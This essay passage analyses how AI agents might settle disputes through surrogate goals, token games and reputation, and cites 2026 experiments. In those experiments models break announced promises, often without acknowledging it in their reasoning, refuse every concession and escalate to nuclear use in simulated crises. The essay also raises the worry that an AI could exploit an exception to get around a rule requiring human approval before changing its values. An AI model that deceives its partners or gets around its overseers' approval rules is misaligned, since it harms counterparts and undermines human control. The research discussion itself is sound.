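*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models from different companies can interpret announcements differently. Groups of five agents announced their plans and then acted, over ten rounds of games such as splitting a restaurant bill. In mixed groups, some models treated the announcements as commitments and others as empty talk. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth.

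Even agents that understand each other perfectly still need to choose the same safe Pareto improvement. The table compares the two token games that players might disagree about in the earlier version of Chicken. One has a milder crash, and the other adds a point to every outcome.

| Outcome for the player | Original game | Milder crash | One extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 | −2 | −8 |
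| Dares while the other swerves | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Swerves while the other dares | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Both swerve | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose Player 1 is certain that he will dare and Player 2 will swerve. He gets 5 in both the original game and the version with the milder crash, so he loses nothing by insisting on the version with the extra point. Player 2 expects him to dare and thinks her own agent will dare one time in four. If they can't agree, they play the original game, which is worth −1.5 to her. The version with the extra point is worth −0.5 to her, and the one with the milder crash is worth 1.75. She gains 1 by accepting his choice, but she does better to hold out for the milder crash if she thinks he is more than 31 percent likely to give way.

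Like Chicken, the selection problem thus favours the more confident player. It may also come up often, since Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players who can sell contracts to outsiders can find a safe Pareto improvement in almost any game except those where one side's gain is always the other's loss. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose renegotiation programs that accept any outcome on a list. These programs make a match more likely but guarantee only a low minimum payoff.

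### Why the losing side would give way

Two stags learn something about which of them would win a real fight by pushing against each other, whereas nobody learns whether Alice's advertisements would have worked when she burns $100. A surrogate threat does not lower r, so the design relies on the agent's altered preferences.

Bob doesn't share his agent's surrogate goal. Suppose the agent agrees to leave the market because Alice has threatened to burn $100. Bob loses $60 to prevent something he doesn't care about, so he gains $60 if he can overrule the agent. If Alice had threatened his business instead, he would have no reason to overrule it, because defying her would save him $60 but cost him $200. A surrogate goal therefore requires either sanctions of at least $60 against Bob or some way to keep him from interfering. A principal who retrains his agent after every concession would be acting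 much like Francis I, who agreed to give up Burgundy and then repudiated the agreement.

It is also unclear how readily AI agents will concede anything. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight of the actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to its starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

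Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they reasoned as if any concession would ruin their reputation.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for single decisions in 76 escalation scenarios and got much milder answers than Payne did. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Part of the difference from Payne's results comes from counting single decisions rather than whole games. Payne's games averaged about sixteen turns, and a model that chose a nuclear option on 8 percent of turns, independently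 each time, would do so at least once in 74 percent of sixteen-turn games.

Payne's crises had no agreed procedure for settling the dispute, so a model that refused to concede wasn't rejecting a verdict. Stubbornness also matters more for simulated wars, which are useless unless the loser hands over the prize, than for surrogate goals. An agent that rarely gives in can still have a surrogate goal, provided it is equally stubborn about threats to that goal and threats to its original goals.

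Inconsistency may be a bigger problem for surrogate goals. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, with the answers in a different order, all five replies agreed only 43 percent of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when North Korea was making the decision, although the rest of the scenario was identical. Real differences between countries could justify some of that variation. But safe Pareto improvements depend on agents playing games with the same structure in the same way, and a model that responds to the names in a scenario may not do so.

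### Going back to the real threat

Germany and Britain had reason to fear retaliation if they used gas, but nobody punishes Alice for going back to the advertisements. She makes the harmless threat only if it works at least as well for her, and Bob can ensure this only if he knows what each threat would cost her.

Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that a threatener often won't target the surrogate goal. Suppose Alice owns a newspaper and can run $100 worth of advertisements for $80. Threatening Bob's business now gains her $18 on average, while the surrogate threat of burning $100 still gains her $12, so she ignores the surrogate goal.

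Bob could have his agent take a threat to burn $80 as seriously as a threat to run the whole campaign. Baumann warns that making the surrogate more attractive in this way deflects more threats but weakens the target's bargaining position. If the agent gives in 70 percent of the time, a threat is worth making only if carrying it out would cost the threatener less than $140. A rival whose advertisements would cost $150 would normally leave Bob alone, but can gain $18 by threatening to burn $80. Each such rival costs Bob $42 on average. If they make up more than 59 percent of his potential threateners, he is better off without the surrogate goal. He could limit the damage by telling his agent to ignore surrogate threats from anyone who couldn't plausibly have made the original one.

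The substitutes humans use for conflict usually leave more room for error because both sides share the savings. In the running example, a coin toss leaves each side 18 better off than a fight, so each would still take part if its fighting costs were somewhat lower than the other side thought. With a surrogate goal, nearly all the savings go to Bob. Alice gains $12 either way, so a small mistake about her costs is enough to make her return to the advertisements.

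### What an outsider can check

Alice also has to believe that the agent cares about burnt money. People usually learn what others want by watching what they do, which Baumann notes is a problem for surrogate goals. The agent could give good evidence of its goal by spending its principal's money to stop strangers from burning their own, but this would waste the principal's resources. If it instead ignores burnt money until somebody makes a threat, Alice has little reason to believe it has the goal.

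A court would have trouble checking afterwards whether Bob's agent gave in as often as it should. The agent should give in 70 percent of the time, so a single refusal doesn't prove that it did anything wrong. By the usual statistical standards, an observer would have to see about 40 threats to distinguish it from an agent that gives in half the time.

Baumann's suggested solution is to build AI systems whose goals everyone can see. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, ran a simpler test of whether language models could predict a short program's behavior from its code. The 239 programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The models had to say whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini,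 was right 88 percent of the time on code without comments or revealing class names. Models did worse on programs that acted partly at random, as Bob's agent does.

In another of their experiments, agents wrote programs that could read each other's code. Agents instructed to deceive their opponents did not earn much more than those opponents, which is encouraging. Newer models can probably read code more accurately, but an agent built on a neural network doesn't have its goals written out in code.

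An error rate of 12 percent would be expensive for Bob. Suppose Alice is 88 percent sure that his agent cares about burnt money, and expects that an agent that doesn't care would never give in to her surrogate threat. She will prefer the surrogate threat only if burning $65 works as well as spending $100 on advertisements. A discount that large would also attract rivals who would otherwise leave Bob alone.

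Token games don't require anyone to know what an agent wants, because outsiders can check afterwards whether the players kept their promises. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that outside enforcement of any kind nearly always needs promises like these. Some of their token games require the players to act at random, but cryptographic coin tosses would let the players prove that they followed the result.

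Even a visible breach may go unpunished if it has no victim. In the token game with the milder crash, two players who both announce Dare must really crash five times in twelve. When the coin requires a crash, each would gain 12 if they both swerved instead. Neither would have any reason to complain, so a court that acts only on complaints would never learn of the breach. Yet the token game fails if players expect to escape the crash. The winner of an English trial by battle, by contrast, always had a reason to call the sheriff. Selling a contract to an outsider, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest in their later paper, gives someone a reason to complain, because the buyer wants the 24 that the players owe when both announce Dare.

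### Whose reputation?

A duellist was a single person with a single reputation, but a company can run thousands of copies of an AI agent, retrain it or replace it. The agent's partners therefore have to decide whose record to judge it by.

Running several copies of an agent can make its reputation more valuable. In the yearly coin toss, the loser accepts the result if it values next year's payoffs at at least 62.5 percent of this year's. Suppose ten copies of an agent each have their own yearly toss, and nobody will toss with any of them again if one refuses to accept a loss. The copy that refuses gains 30, but the ten together lose 180 a year, so their principal has reason to comply even if it values next year's payoffs at only 15 percent of this year's. But if all ten lose and refuse at the same moment, the gain is also ten times larger, and the threshold returns to 62.5 percent.

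Replacing agents makes their reputations less valuable. Suppose a principal values next year's payoffs at 90 percent of this year's, and each year there is a 40 percent chance that it replaces its agent with a new one that partners treat as a stranger. Because a bad record then matters only until the next replacement, the effective weight on next year falls to 54 percent, which is too little to deter defection. Partners can avoid this by keeping records on principals instead of agents, much as the law merchant kept the names of merchants who hadn't paid. But a company's record may be a poor guide to how its newest model will behave.

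Even a single model's record of keeping its word may not carry over from one kind of dispute to another. In the repeated games that Shi and colleagues ran, Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke 61.9 percent of them in another. Llama 4 Maverick broke between 10.2 and 98.6 percent of its announcements, depending on the game. Some breaches did no harm. In the restaurant game, the Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive meal and then nearly always ordered the cheap one, which left them all better off than if they had done as they said.

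*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in games played only once. The models broke their promises in 56.6 percent of cases, mostly without acknowledging it in their written reasoning. But the researchers had assigned the promises, and breaking one carried no penalty. The result suggests that agents will need sanctions, as the compliance condition implies people do, but the study does not show how well agents would respond to them.

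Payne's simulated crises show how a reputation can mislead when there is a deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually avoided nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight. In one game it held back for eighteen turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn, just after its opponent, Gemini, had cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on its threats. A random accident built into the simulation then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war. Payne can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios that had them, but the theory of reputation predicts this change, since a player with no future dealings has no reason to protect its reputation.

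Claude's record was misleading in a different way, because its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels, in 60 to 70 percent of cases, it went further than it had announced. Its opponents failed to adjust.

### One dispute, settled in moments

The strongest reason to expect AI agents to do better than people is that their principals may be able to bind them. The leaders of Myanmar's army could not have proved in 2015 that they would accept a defeat in 2020. An AI agent might hand a dispute to another program that can only follow published instructions. If that program cannot fight after losing, the compliance condition no longer matters, however high r is.

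The same ability could make some disputes worse. DiGiovanni describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may commit before either learns that the demands are incompatible. If each acted at a random moment within an hour and verification took one minute, this would happen only about 3 percent of the time. But an AI that expects the other to yield to an existing commitment has a reason to go first. If both commit as soon as they can, even a one-second delay in verification is enough for both to end up bound to incompatible demands.

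Each AI could promise to withdraw its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni doubts this would solve the problem, because an opponent who saw the promise could exploit it by demanding more. Political leaders who have both promised voters that they will stand firm are in a similar position, but they usually have days or weeks to look for a way out.

A renegotiation program would limit the harm from incompatible demands if both AIs include one before they commit. DiGiovanni worries that developers could accidentally rule this out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any human. Developers may reasonably hesitate, since an AI that judges for itself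 whether anyone is reachable could use the exception to get around the rule.

People also had many chances to improve their substitutes. Duellists learned from earlier duels and wrote down what to do about misfires. AI agents may face one very large dispute with no earlier ones to learn from, so their first attempt may be their only one. The experiments suggest that first attempts can go badly. In the restaurant game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke all its announcements in the first round, before it had seen any results, but only 6 percent in the second. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, both Claude and GPT-5.2 broke nearly all of their announcements at first but fewer than one in ten by the end.

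Developers could run agents through thousands of practice disputes, which is more experience than any duellist could have had. The practice would have to include deadlines and final moves, because GPT-5.2 looked harmless in Payne's games until it faced a deadline. Repetition doesn't guarantee improvement, though. The Argives, for example, proposed to refight the battle for Thyrea on terms as vague as the first time.
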